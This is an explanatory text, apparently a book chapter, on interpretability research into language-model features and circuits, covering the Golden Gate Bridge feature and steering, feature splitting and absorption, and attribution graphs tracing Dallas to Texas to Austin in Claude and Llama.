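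The models' own activations changed much less, at least for broad topics. Li and colleagues trained linear probes to detect properties such as whether a headline was about business. After the targeted changes, the share of cases the probes missed rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that much of the instability comes from the autoencoder, but a probe for business news could easily miss a finer change in how the model represents the headline.

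The synonym test is more relevant to ordinary use, because people rarely choose their words to disrupt an autoencoder's features. Synonyms never switched off any of the strongly active features that the researchers tracked individually, so the features that changed must have been among the others, which were mostly weaker. This fits the view that the strong activations are the meaningful ones, but it also means that a full list of active features depends partly on which synonyms a text happens to use.

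### Turning the feature up

So far the evidence concerns what activates the feature. To find out what the feature does, Templeton and colleagues steered the model by clamping it, which means holding its activation at a chosen value. They split each residual stream vector into the autoencoder's reconstruction and the error left over, changed the feature's activation in the reconstruction, and added the error back unchanged. This is the same as computing

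*x*′ = *x* + (*c* − *f*) *d*

where *x* is the original vector, *f* the feature's activation on that token, *c* the chosen value and *d* the feature's direction. Suppose the feature's highest activation in the training data is 8 and the researchers clamp it to ten times that, so *c* is 80. On a token that has nothing to do with the bridge, *f* is 0 and the model gets an extra 80*d*. On a token where the feature is already at 8, it gets 72*d*. The team did this at every token, including those the model wrote itself.

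When the team clamped the bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. The blog post *Reading* quotes an answer in which the model described its physical form as "the iconic bridge itself, with its beautiful orange color". Clamping the transport feature to five times its maximum made the model mention a bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have. The team had interpreted these features only from text that activated them, so the interpretations could easily have failed when the team changed the features in conversations where they were inactive.

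Anthropic then put a steered model online for 24 hours as "Golden Gate Claude". Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that couldn't wait to cross its beloved bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic emphasised that the model had no hidden instruction to talk about the bridge and no extra training, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to its activations. The change was precise in that it involved a single direction, but it made the model bring up the bridge in answers to most questions, relevant or not.

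The settings were also far outside the feature's normal range. The team usually had to set a feature above its highest activation in the training data to get interesting results. They suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, whereas related features are normally active together. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically produced nonsense, such as the same token repeated. Golden Gate Claude therefore shows that the direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but not how much the feature contributes at its normal activation levels.

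A feature for errors in code is more convincing evidence, because the team tested it against other explanations and both raised and lowered its activity. It was active on a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of typos. It was also active on code that divided by zero. When the team clamped it to three times its maximum, the model responded to correct code with an invented error message. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum, the model responded to code with a real bug by giving the result that the correct code would have produced.

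The team also compared features with directions from the difference in means, calculated from only one or two examples of each concept. The simpler method steered the model about as well in two of seven cases. In the other five, only the feature worked. They note that the simpler method might do as well or better with more examples.

### The same feature in different contexts

Steering always adds the same direction, but its effect on the output can vary because later layers process it together with the rest of the text. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation in Gemma 2 2B, using three dictionaries of about 65,000 features each.

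They took up to 64 contexts in which a feature was active and ran the rest of the model twice for each, once with the rebuilt activation vector and once with the feature removed from it:

effect = next-token scores without the feature − next-token scores with it

The effect of removing a feature is a list of numbers, one for each token in the vocabulary. If removing the feature always raises and lowers the same tokens in the same proportions, all its effects point in one direction. But removing a feature for France might make "Japan" more likely in one context and "Spanish" more likely in another. These effects would point in different directions, even though the feature represents France both times.

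The closest match to the bridge feature was a group of features that an automated method had selected for helping to represent which country a city is in. Of these, 10,632 were active in enough contexts to analyse, and only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. Depending on the dictionary, another 14 to 36 percent had effects that varied only within a small number of directions. Most of the rest showed no simple pattern.

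This is strong evidence against assuming that a clearly labelled feature will change the output the same way in every context, but weaker evidence against the label. A feature could make a model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge in every conversation and still raise the probability of "toll" as the next word in one and "fog" in another. The selection was also very broad. In one dictionary it included 12,900 features, about a fifth of the total, and many may have had only a slight connection with countries.

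Hoang and colleagues also removed features that were active at their ordinary strength, whereas Golden Gate Claude ran with one feature held far above its ordinary strength. A change that large may hide differences between contexts that matter at normal levels. Finding out what the bridge feature normally does would require removing it while the model processes many ordinary passages about the bridge, then checking whether the model's continuations, and not just its next words, move away from the subject.

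## San Francisco and its related concepts

The bridge feature is one of about 12 million living features in the largest of Claude 3 Sonnet's three dictionaries, and quite a few of the others are also about San Francisco. If directions represent concepts, the angles between them might reflect how the concepts are related. Comparing the three dictionaries shows how much the pattern found for San Francisco depends on the dictionary.

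### The angle between two features

Researchers usually compare two directions by their cosine similarity, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In an invented example, the direction for the bridge is (2, 1, 2), the one for Alcatraz is (1, 2, 2) and the one for tax law is (2, −2, −1). Each has length 3, so the cosine similarity of any two is their dot product divided by 3 × 3 = 9. The bridge and Alcatraz have a dot product of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. The bridge and tax law have a dot product of 4 − 2 − 2 = 0, so their cosine similarity is 0.

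In a real residual stream, much lower cosine similarities can be meaningful. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a similarity between −0.03 and 0.03 about 95 percent of the time, so 0.3 would be far too high to be chance.

Templeton and colleagues used this measure on the columns of the decoder to map the features around the bridge feature. Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close by. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite National Park and Solano County were further away, and those for tourist destinations such as the Isle of Skye and the Médoc wine region were further still. Anthropic's announcement of the study also lists the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo* among the neighbours.

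People can think of a link between San Francisco and almost anything, so a list of neighbours is weak evidence by itself. The links also get looser as the distance grows, which is more convincing. The map around an immunology feature is stronger evidence too, because features for legal and social immunity form a cluster well apart from the medical ones. If the distances only reflected shared words, the two groups would probably be closer.

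### From one feature to eleven

The smallest dictionary has a San Francisco feature. In the larger ones, Templeton and colleagues found several narrower features close to it:

| Features in the dictionary | Living features | San Francisco features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 12 million | 11 |

This is feature splitting. The city's share of the live features stayed at roughly one in a million, so it got more features as the dictionary grew. Split features have similar directions but needn't be active together. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites the base64 feature in Anthropic's one-layer model, which split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text.

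Whether one broad feature or several narrow ones is better for the autoencoder depends on the price of an active feature. Suppose a passage mentions *k* landmarks in San Francisco. Each landmark adds the city's direction plus a part of its own with length α, and these parts are at right angles to each other and to the city's direction. A single San Francisco feature leaves out the landmarks' own parts, so its reconstruction error is *k*α². If each active feature costs λ, the total loss is λ + *k*α². With one feature per landmark, the reconstruction is exact and the loss is *k*λ. The single feature is therefore cheaper when

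λ > α² *k* / (*k* − 1)

For three landmarks and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.375. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues derived this formula in *HiPACE* (2026) and found that it predicted the switch in artificial data to within 15 percent in all 30 settings they tested. The formula compares only the penalties for using features already in the dictionary. A small dictionary may not have room for the landmarks, even if using separate features would incur a lower penalty.

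Larger dictionaries also contain features for things that smaller ones leave out. Near San Francisco, the two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. Leask and colleagues studied this difference in GPT-2 Small, an old language model, by adding features from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768. If a feature had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every feature in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually improved the reconstruction, so it contained something new. Adding a feature with a closer match usually made the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice. Of the 1,536 features, 657 were new in this sense.

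One of the new features was for the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than on other text, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

Some features in larger dictionaries each closely resembled several features in the smaller one, which suggests that they combine concepts. Leask and colleagues give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary could have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square would activate two. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, so a blue square would activate one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine, although the six describe the network more simply. Some of the eleven San Francisco features may be such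 combinations, for example the city plus restaurants.

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the decoder columns of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It learned 2,304 simpler features and rebuilt each column from about four of them. The Einstein feature, for example, broke down into patterns for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A language model that read only the descriptions of the parts picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the second autoencoder explained only 55 percent of the variation in the columns, so the parts don't fully account for the features.

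### Which neurons represent San Francisco?

The smallest dictionary has one list of weights for San Francisco, while the largest has eleven similar lists, probably none of which covers everything about the city. The weights are on positions in the residual stream, so a researcher would still have to trace them back to neurons. Claude 3 Sonnet is the same model in both cases, so the number of lists depends on the dictionary's size and training as well as on the model.

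The features still aren't arbitrary. The San Francisco feature and the eleven narrower ones are close together in the same space, and a direction can have a real effect on the model even if a larger dictionary would divide it. But the right level of detail depends on the purpose. A researcher who wants to find every passage about San Francisco would probably prefer the broad feature, or the sum of the eleven narrow ones. Someone who wants to know whether the model is processing the city's housing market or its cable cars needs a larger dictionary. Leask and colleagues also recommend trying several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. They studied only two language models and no very large dictionaries, but the San Francisco feature splits at a much larger scale too.

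### What the dictionary leaves out

To test whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features most active on the last token. Claude then wrote an explanation of each feature, and a person judged whether any explanation was specific to the concept. For Feynman, "mid-20th-century physicists, especially Feynman" would barely qualify, and "mid-20th-century physicists" would be too broad.

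This test found features for only about 60 percent of the London boroughs, although the model could name tens of individual streets in many of them. The test could have missed weaker features because it looked only at the top five, but the gap is still large.

As the previous section described, more frequent concepts are more likely to have a feature, which helps to explain the San Francisco counts. The threshold frequency is about once in a million tokens for the smallest dictionary and once in 12 million for the largest. Suppose, for illustration, that San Francisco comes up once in 100,000 tokens and one of its neighbourhoods once in 5 million. The smallest dictionary would probably have a feature for the city but not the neighbourhood, and the largest would probably have features for both.

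The frequencies in the study are rough because the team counted them by searching for names, so the count for the metal lead included uses of the verb "to lead". The team also could not tell whether the relevant frequency was the one in Claude's training text or the one in the autoencoder's, since the two were very similar.

### A general feature with holes in it

Even when a dictionary has a feature for a concept, the feature can be inactive on clear examples of that concept. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) traced one cause. They used first letters as the concepts because the correct answer is known for every word. They showed Gemma 2 2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and then asked for the first letter of another word. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations at that word's token, then looked for the features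 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries that best matched each probe.

Feature 6,510 in one of these dictionaries looked like a feature for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", even though the model could spell the word and the probe could detect its S. Feature 1,085, which responds to "short", "SHORT" and similar forms, was active instead.

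Feature 1,085's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of feature 6,510's. But it was about five times as active on "short" as feature 6,510 typically was on the S words it did detect, so it added about as much of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for S over other letters far more than ablating any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed only the S part of feature 1,085's direction and repeated the test, the ablation no longer had a significant effect, so the feature for "short" was also supplying the information that the word starts with S.

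In feature absorption, a narrow feature's direction comes to include part of a general feature's direction, and the general feature stops being active on the cases the narrow one covers.

The same thing could happen to a city and its landmark. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose San Francisco adds a vector *s* to the activations and the Golden Gate Bridge adds a vector *g*. Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. Every passage about the bridge is also about San Francisco, so its activation vector is *s* + *g*. Two dictionaries can rebuild it perfectly:

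| | Separate features | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the bridge feature | *g* | (*s* + *g*) / √2 |
| Active on a passage about cable cars | San Francisco at 1 | San Francisco at 1 |
| Active on a passage about the bridge | San Francisco at 1, bridge at 1 | bridge at 1.41 |
| Total activation on the bridge passage | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbed version has a lower L1 penalty. It would also have a lower penalty if the penalty counted active features, because it uses one instead of two. But its San Francisco feature is inactive on a passage about the city's most famous sight, so someone using that feature to find text about San Francisco would miss the passage, even though the reconstruction still contains *s*.

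Absorption might also be part of why the landmarks' features are close together. In this example, the bridge feature that has absorbed San Francisco's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the San Francisco feature. If the Alcatraz feature absorbed the city's direction in the same way, it would have a similarity of 0.5 with the bridge feature, even though the parts specific to each landmark are at right angles. We can't tell from the map of Claude 3 Sonnet's features how much of the similarity comes from absorption.

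Absorption saves activation in the example because the bridge never appears without the city. Chanin and colleagues tested this condition with four artificial features at right angles in 50 dimensions. When all four appeared independently, an autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one could appear only with another, the autoencoder's general feature failed to activate in the presence of the narrow one, which absorbed its direction. The other two features were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting.

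*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the general feature becomes a leftover category. The San Francisco feature would come to mean "San Francisco, but none of the landmarks that have their own features". Ordinary splitting is often less of a problem. In one Gemma dictionary, the letter L has separate features for capital and lower-case letters, and a researcher who knows about both can use them together. With absorption, nobody would think to add a feature for "short" to one for words starting with S.

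Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in wider dictionaries and in those with fewer active features per token. So enlarging a dictionary to include missing boroughs can make its existing features less reliable. This may partly explain why Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries. Chanin's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts a case only if the general feature is completely inactive and one other feature has by far the largest effect.

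Newer training methods try to reduce absorption. *C²R* (2026) encourages an autoencoder to use its features consistently across inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction. *Tree SAE* (2026) trains an autoencoder to learn general and specific features as a hierarchy. A hierarchy suits San Francisco and its landmarks only if the model's own concepts form a tree.

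### Concepts as sets of inputs

So far, "the San Francisco feature" has meant a feature that seems close enough to the city. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces this loose comparison with one between sets. A concept is the set of inputs it applies to, and a feature's set is the inputs on which it is active. Several features together form a unit, whose set is the inputs on which all of them are active.

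Take six invented passages and three features:

| Passage | About San Francisco? | California | Steep hills | Bridges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable cars on Nob Hill | yes | active | active | |
| A walk up Lombard Street | yes | active | active | |
| The Golden Gate Bridge from Twin Peaks | yes | active | active | active |
| Film studios in Los Angeles | no | active | | |
| The streets below Edinburgh Castle | no | | active | |
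| Brooklyn Bridge at night | no | | | active |

Zhang and colleagues define three levels of match:

- **Detection** requires a unit to be active on every input in the concept. The California feature detects San Francisco here, although it is also active on Los Angeles.
- **Separation** also requires the unit to exclude every other input in the data. California and steep hills together separate San Francisco from the other passages.
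- **Approximation** measures the fit over all possible activation vectors, including ones that no passage in the data produces. The unit's set must nearly coincide with the concept, with a total error of at most some chosen ε.

A unit can pass the separation test only because the data lack hard cases. For example, a passage about the Hollywood Hills would activate both California and steep hills, so adding it to the table would break the match.

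The table also shows why concepts and features don't match one to one. Two features cover San Francisco, and each also covers part of another city. Combining features greatly increases what a dictionary can represent. With 1,000 features, at most 1,000 concepts can each have their own feature, but there are 500,500 ways to choose one or two features. This is only an upper limit, since many pairs may never be active together or may not pick out anything useful.

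Geometry also limits which concepts a combination of features can represent. Each ReLU feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so the region where several features are all active can't have holes or dents. The features can therefore separate a concept from everything else only if no other inputs lie between the concept's inputs. If passages about the bridge lay in the middle of the other San Francisco passages, no combination of ReLU features could pick out "San Francisco except the bridge". Even when a suitable combination is possible, the theory doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

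### Letters that don't match their features

Zhang and colleagues returned to first letters in Gemma 2 2B to test how well the sets match in practice, using 168,964 tokens and 36 dictionaries. For each letter, they looked at the features active on at least 70 percent of the letter's tokens and took the one with the smallest set. They called it a match if at least 70 percent of the feature's tokens started with the letter.

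The feature matched the letter's tokens in only 5 percent of the 936 combinations of dictionary and letter. In another 55 percent, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens in total. For example, the feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". These features seem to represent something like "the letter near the start", which is a sensible concept but not the one the researchers were looking for. A written rule for the B feature scored 0.93 on a balanced sample of new tokens but only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary, so testing only on the balanced sample would have hidden the mismatch.

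The number of active features per token mattered as much as the dictionary's size. For each letter's set in a TopK dictionary of about 4,000 features, Zhang and colleagues counted how many features in a dictionary of about 65,000 fell mostly inside that set. The median count was 579 with 40 active features per token, 1,922 with 160 and 39,400 with 640. Absorption nearly disappeared as the number of active features rose, but the features became much less specific. At 640, the main feature for a letter was active on at least half the tokens of about nine different letters.

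Chanin and colleagues proved that a strict hierarchy between features is enough to cause absorption, but the features in this experiment mostly just overlapped. In one dictionary, the S feature missed 486 tokens because of absorption, and a single other feature absorbed 306 of them. That feature responds to "st" anywhere in a token, and only 56 percent of its tokens start with S. None of the 7,067 absorbing features in the study was a special case of the general feature it replaced, and about half their tokens started with other letters. In the San Francisco example, the absorbing feature could be one for suspension bridges everywhere.

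Two features together sometimes represented a clear concept that neither represented alone. For example, one feature responded to ancient peoples, rulers and places, and another to words for outdated things. Both responded to words such as "ancient", "fossil" and "antiquity". Zhang and colleagues studied 120 pairs of features that were active together unusually often. For 31 percent of the pairs, a short rule described the shared tokens well.

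They also connect this to Cammarata's reading of the neuron that responded to cats and cars. In their terms, the neuron's set is a concept even if people have no word for it, so whether the neuron counts as polysemantic depends on which concepts it is compared with. It has two meanings when compared with only "cat" and "car", but if Cammarata is right, it has one when "V shape" is included.

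## From Dallas to Texas to Austin: concepts in order across layers

The San Francisco features came from a single layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, so the angles between them describe one stage of the model's computation. But a model may have to get from one concept to another to answer a question. A person asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas would first think of Texas and then of Austin. A language model might take the same two steps across its layers, or it might have memorised that "capital", "state" and "Dallas" together go with "Austin". Both would give the same answer, so to tell which happens, researchers look for the circuit behind the answer, meaning the neurons or features that produce it and the connections between them.

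In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the circuit through learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In 2026, Arora and colleagues looked for the same steps among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

### Features that stand in for neurons

Sparse autoencoders are awkward for tracing circuits. They describe the activations at one place, but an MLP block sits between the features of one layer and those of the next, and its nonlinear function makes the effect of each feature depend on what else is active. A transcoder avoids this problem by learning to predict the MLP block's output from its input, using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Those features then replace the block's neurons.

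Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on the method, used a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream in one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and all later ones. For layer 3, for example, the transcoder computes

*a*₃ = JumpReLU(*W*enc *x*₃)

*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁→₃ *a*₁ + *W*₂→₃ *a*₂ + *W*₃→₃ *a*₃

Here *x*₃ is the residual stream vector, *a*₃ lists the activations of layer 3's features, and *ŷ*₃ is the predicted MLP output, which includes contributions from the features of layers 1 and 2. Training minimises the squared prediction error over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

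*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* explains why the extra connections help. Suppose ten MLP blocks in a row each strengthen the same Texas signal. Ten separate transcoders would tend to learn ten Texas features, and the circuit would show them as ten steps. A cross-layer transcoder can represent the contributions of all ten blocks with one feature.

The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, but even a large transcoder is a rough copy of the model. In an 18-layer test model, Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP block with their best transcoder and compared the most likely next token. It matched the original on 50 percent of prompts. (They used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 percent confidence, which left out the easy ones.)

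For a single prompt, they can reproduce the original model's output exactly. They run the model, record which tokens its attention blocks read from and how much each layer rescaled the stream, and hold those values fixed. They then correct the transcoder's error at every layer and token. Nobody can interpret these corrections, called error nodes, but their size shows how much of the computation the features fail to explain.

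### An attribution score by hand

Once attention and rescaling are fixed, the input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error nodes. Each contribution is the source's activation multiplied by the weight of the connection. An attribution graph is a diagram of all these contributions.

Take an invented network with a Dallas feature at 2 and a capital feature at 3. The Texas feature gets 1.5 times the Dallas feature's activation, so it is also at 3. The score for the next token "Austin" is

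2 × Texas + 1 × capital + 0.5 × Dallas = 6 + 3 + 1 = 10

A feature's attribution score is its activation multiplied by the rise in the "Austin" score for each unit that the feature goes up:

| Feature | Activation | Rise in "Austin" per unit | Attribution score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Capital | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Dallas | 2 | 0.5 + 1.5 × 2 = 3.5 | 7 |

Of Dallas's 7 points, 6 reach "Austin" through Texas and 1 goes there directly. The three scores add up to more than 10 because the 6 points that pass through Texas are counted in both Dallas's score and Texas's. The scores for Dallas and capital, where this small network starts, add up to exactly 10.

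In a real model, the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the features and connections that most influence the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20 percent. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections remain, so they group similar features by hand into "supernodes". For a prompt that asks for the acronym of a name containing "Digital", they grouped three features that respond to the word in different contexts, because only its first letter mattered there. They tried to automate the grouping, but no single method covered every case.

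### Swapping Texas for California

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model completed it with "Austin". In the simplified graph, features for Dallas promoted features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" promoted a group that the researchers called "say a capital", because it raised the scores of capital cities in general. The Texas and "say a capital" groups both promoted "say Austin". The graph also had a shortcut that did not go through Texas.

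The graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the transcoder might reach the same answer differently from the model. To test it, the researchers first named the groups, then suppressed each one in the original model by setting its activation to a negative multiple of its usual value. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas group but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" group weakened "say a capital" but left Texas largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model continued with something other than a capital.

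Swapping the state features is a better test of whether Texas is a real intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues traced the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching circuit that went through California to Sacramento. Then, in the Dallas sentence, they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", although the sentence still contained "Dallas" and never mentioned California. We would not expect this if the model had only memorised the link from Dallas to Austin. Similar swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but in some of them the new features had to be activated more strongly.

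The swap doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. With Texas pushed below zero and California switched on, the shortcut's modest direct push towards "Austin" could easily be outweighed. The effects on other features are also weaker evidence than they look, because the intervention method holds earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees some of the agreement with the graph. Lindsey and colleagues rely mainly on the changes in the model's answer.

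Each graph applies to one prompt, because a different sentence has a different attention pattern. The graph includes the information that attention moved from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence, but not why attention moved it, because the pattern is fixed in advance. Ameisen and colleagues also tried calculating one weight for each pair of features that would apply to all prompts. They found many large weights between features that are never active together, so those weights have no effect. The strongest connections of a feature for naming a game were also often to features with no clear relation to games. Weighting the connections by how often the two features were active together made many more of them interpretable, but the results then depended heavily on those statistics.

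The researchers also chose the Dallas example because their method worked on it. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, has a graph of the Dallas sentence for Google's Gemma 2 2B, made with a separate transcoder for each layer.

### The same question in Llama's neurons

Arora and colleagues skipped the transcoder and calculated attribution scores for the neurons themselves. This avoids the error nodes, since neurons are part of the model. It also removes the need to train a transcoder and avoids problems such as absorption.

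Neurons are harder to score than transcoder features because the nonlinear functions remain. The slope measures the effect of a tiny change in a neuron's activation, so it may poorly predict the effect of switching the neuron off. Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the slope over several steps between a baseline and the actual activation. In this study it took ten backward passes through the model, and the estimates can still be noisy.

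Arora and colleagues used a method called RelP, which needs only one pass. It holds the attention patterns, the rescaling and the curved part of Swish constant at their values on the current input. Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two readings. If the readings are 3 and 2, and we ignore the curve of Swish, the activation is 6. The slope with respect to the first reading is 2, so its attribution is 3 × 2 = 6. The second reading's attribution is also 2 × 3 = 6. The two attributions add up to 12, twice the activation, and the total would double again at every further gated neuron along the path. RelP halves both, so the attributions at each layer add up to the output score.

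The team wrote 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and started the model's reply with "Answer:". The target was the sum of the scores of the five most likely next tokens. A neuron stayed in the circuit if its attribution score was at least 0.5 percent of the target. The team also removed 12 neurons that appeared at many tokens in every dataset, because a neuron that is always active is little help in explaining how the model answers a particular question.

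For the Dallas question this left 257 of the model's 458,752 neurons. From these, the researchers picked 23 by hand whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) | Notes from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0, 5 | one mainly for Houston, one for various places in Texas |
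| State | 6 | 0, 2, 4, 19, 21, 21 | one specific to English, one multilingual |
| Capital | 6 | 3, 4, 13, 16, 19, 20 | one for Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6, 21 | |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17, 21, 23, 23 | all four mention "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30, 31, 31 | one for words ending in "un" |

Dallas, Texas and Austin appear in the expected order. The Dallas neurons are in layers 0 and 5, the first Texas neuron is in layer 6, and the neurons that promote "Austin" are in the last two layers. The other groups are less tidy. The "capital" neurons are spread over 18 layers, and one "say a capital" neuron comes before the second Texas neuron. This is possible because the residual stream carries information forward, so a concept doesn't have to be used in the very next layer. (Whether a neuron's output keeps its meaning on the way is a separate question.)

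The group names also describe the neurons' roles in this question better than they describe what the neurons respond to in general. On ordinary text, one of the two Dallas neurons responds mostly to Houston. It probably helps here because both cities are in Texas, but a researcher looking for a Dallas neuron would have passed over it. Thirteen of the 23 neurons, including this one and one of the two Texas neurons, contribute through their negative pole, so looking only at examples from the positive pole would have been misleading.

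### Steering the groups and a single neuron

To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all the neurons in a group by a number between −4 and 4. Five of the six groups could change the model's top answer, and the changes made sense. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. Because they chose the multiplier separately for each group, the result shows that these neurons can change the answer, but not that they are the main cause of the answer at their normal activations.

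The "state" group did not change the top answer at any setting. One possible reason is that the question has an obvious answer without the word "state". Another may be that the target was the sum of the top five scores. A neuron that raises the scores of "Texas" and "Oklahoma" adds to that sum even if it doesn't help "Austin" rank first. Six neurons can also each pass a threshold of 0.5 percent and still have a small combined effect.

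The team then took the neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group, neuron 8,079 in layer 23, and tested its negative pole on all 50 questions by multiplying its activation by values from 0 to 2. On most of the questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This fits the two-step account well, because if the step from a state to its capital fails, the model is left with the state. It is also better evidence than the 23 neurons for one question, because the same neuron had the same effect on many questions that the researchers had not used to name it.

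The neuron doesn't represent any particular capital, so to get from Dallas to Austin, the model has to combine it with neurons that carry information about Texas.

### Testing a whole circuit

The Dallas study tested groups of neurons, but it did not test whether the 257 neurons are enough to produce the answer. Arora and colleagues ran that kind of test on a simpler task, in which the model chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", it should prefer "have" to "has". The measure *m* is the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one.

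Arora and colleagues apply the two checks from the first section, using mean ablation. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference that remains with only the circuit intact:

faithfulness = (*m* with only the circuit − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

Completeness is the share that remains when they ablate the circuit instead:

completeness = (*m* without the circuit − *m* with everything ablated) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with everything ablated)

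Suppose the full model scores "have" 4.5 points above the alternative. This gap is 0.5 with everything ablated, 4.1 with only the circuit intact, and 0.7 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then (4.1 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (0.7 − 0.5) / (4.5 − 0.5) = 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and, confusingly, 0 on completeness, because ablating a complete circuit leaves nothing that can do the task.

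The researchers chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four sentence patterns and tested them on 40 new pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. The circuit therefore also works on examples that weren't used to find it, but all the sentences follow simple templates, so the result may not hold for ordinary text.

This circuit is also ordered across both layers and words. In sentences like the one about secretaries, the neurons that matter at "secretaries" and "near" are generally in the middle layers and track whether the noun is plural. Neuron 4,140 in layer 17, for example, activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. At "cars", the last word before the verb, the neurons that matter are mostly in very late layers and track the form of the verb.

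### A factor of 100

In earlier comparisons, circuits of neurons appeared much larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. According to Arora and colleagues, much of the difference came from where researchers took their measurements. Those researchers had used the output of the MLP block, after the "down projection" that multiplies each neuron's activation by its output vector and adds up the results. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before this step, the circuits for verb agreement were about 100 times smaller.

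Suppose a block has one active neuron, with an activation of 2 and the output vector (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Before the down projection, its effect is one number, 2. Afterwards it is four numbers, (1, −1, 1, 1), and a circuit has to include all four to keep the effect. In Llama the output has 4,096 positions, and each one mixes contributions from 14,336 neurons. The activations also have a privileged basis, while the positions in the output are as arbitrary as those in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis, and it fits two of their other observations. The attribution scores of activations varied more, so fewer of them added up to the same total. The highest scores for activations also came from all depths of the model, while those for block outputs were almost all in the last two layers.

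With the older integrated-gradients method, circuits of neurons were still somewhat larger than circuits of sparse autoencoder features. RelP eliminated the remaining difference in size. Results for Google's Gemma 2 models were similar.

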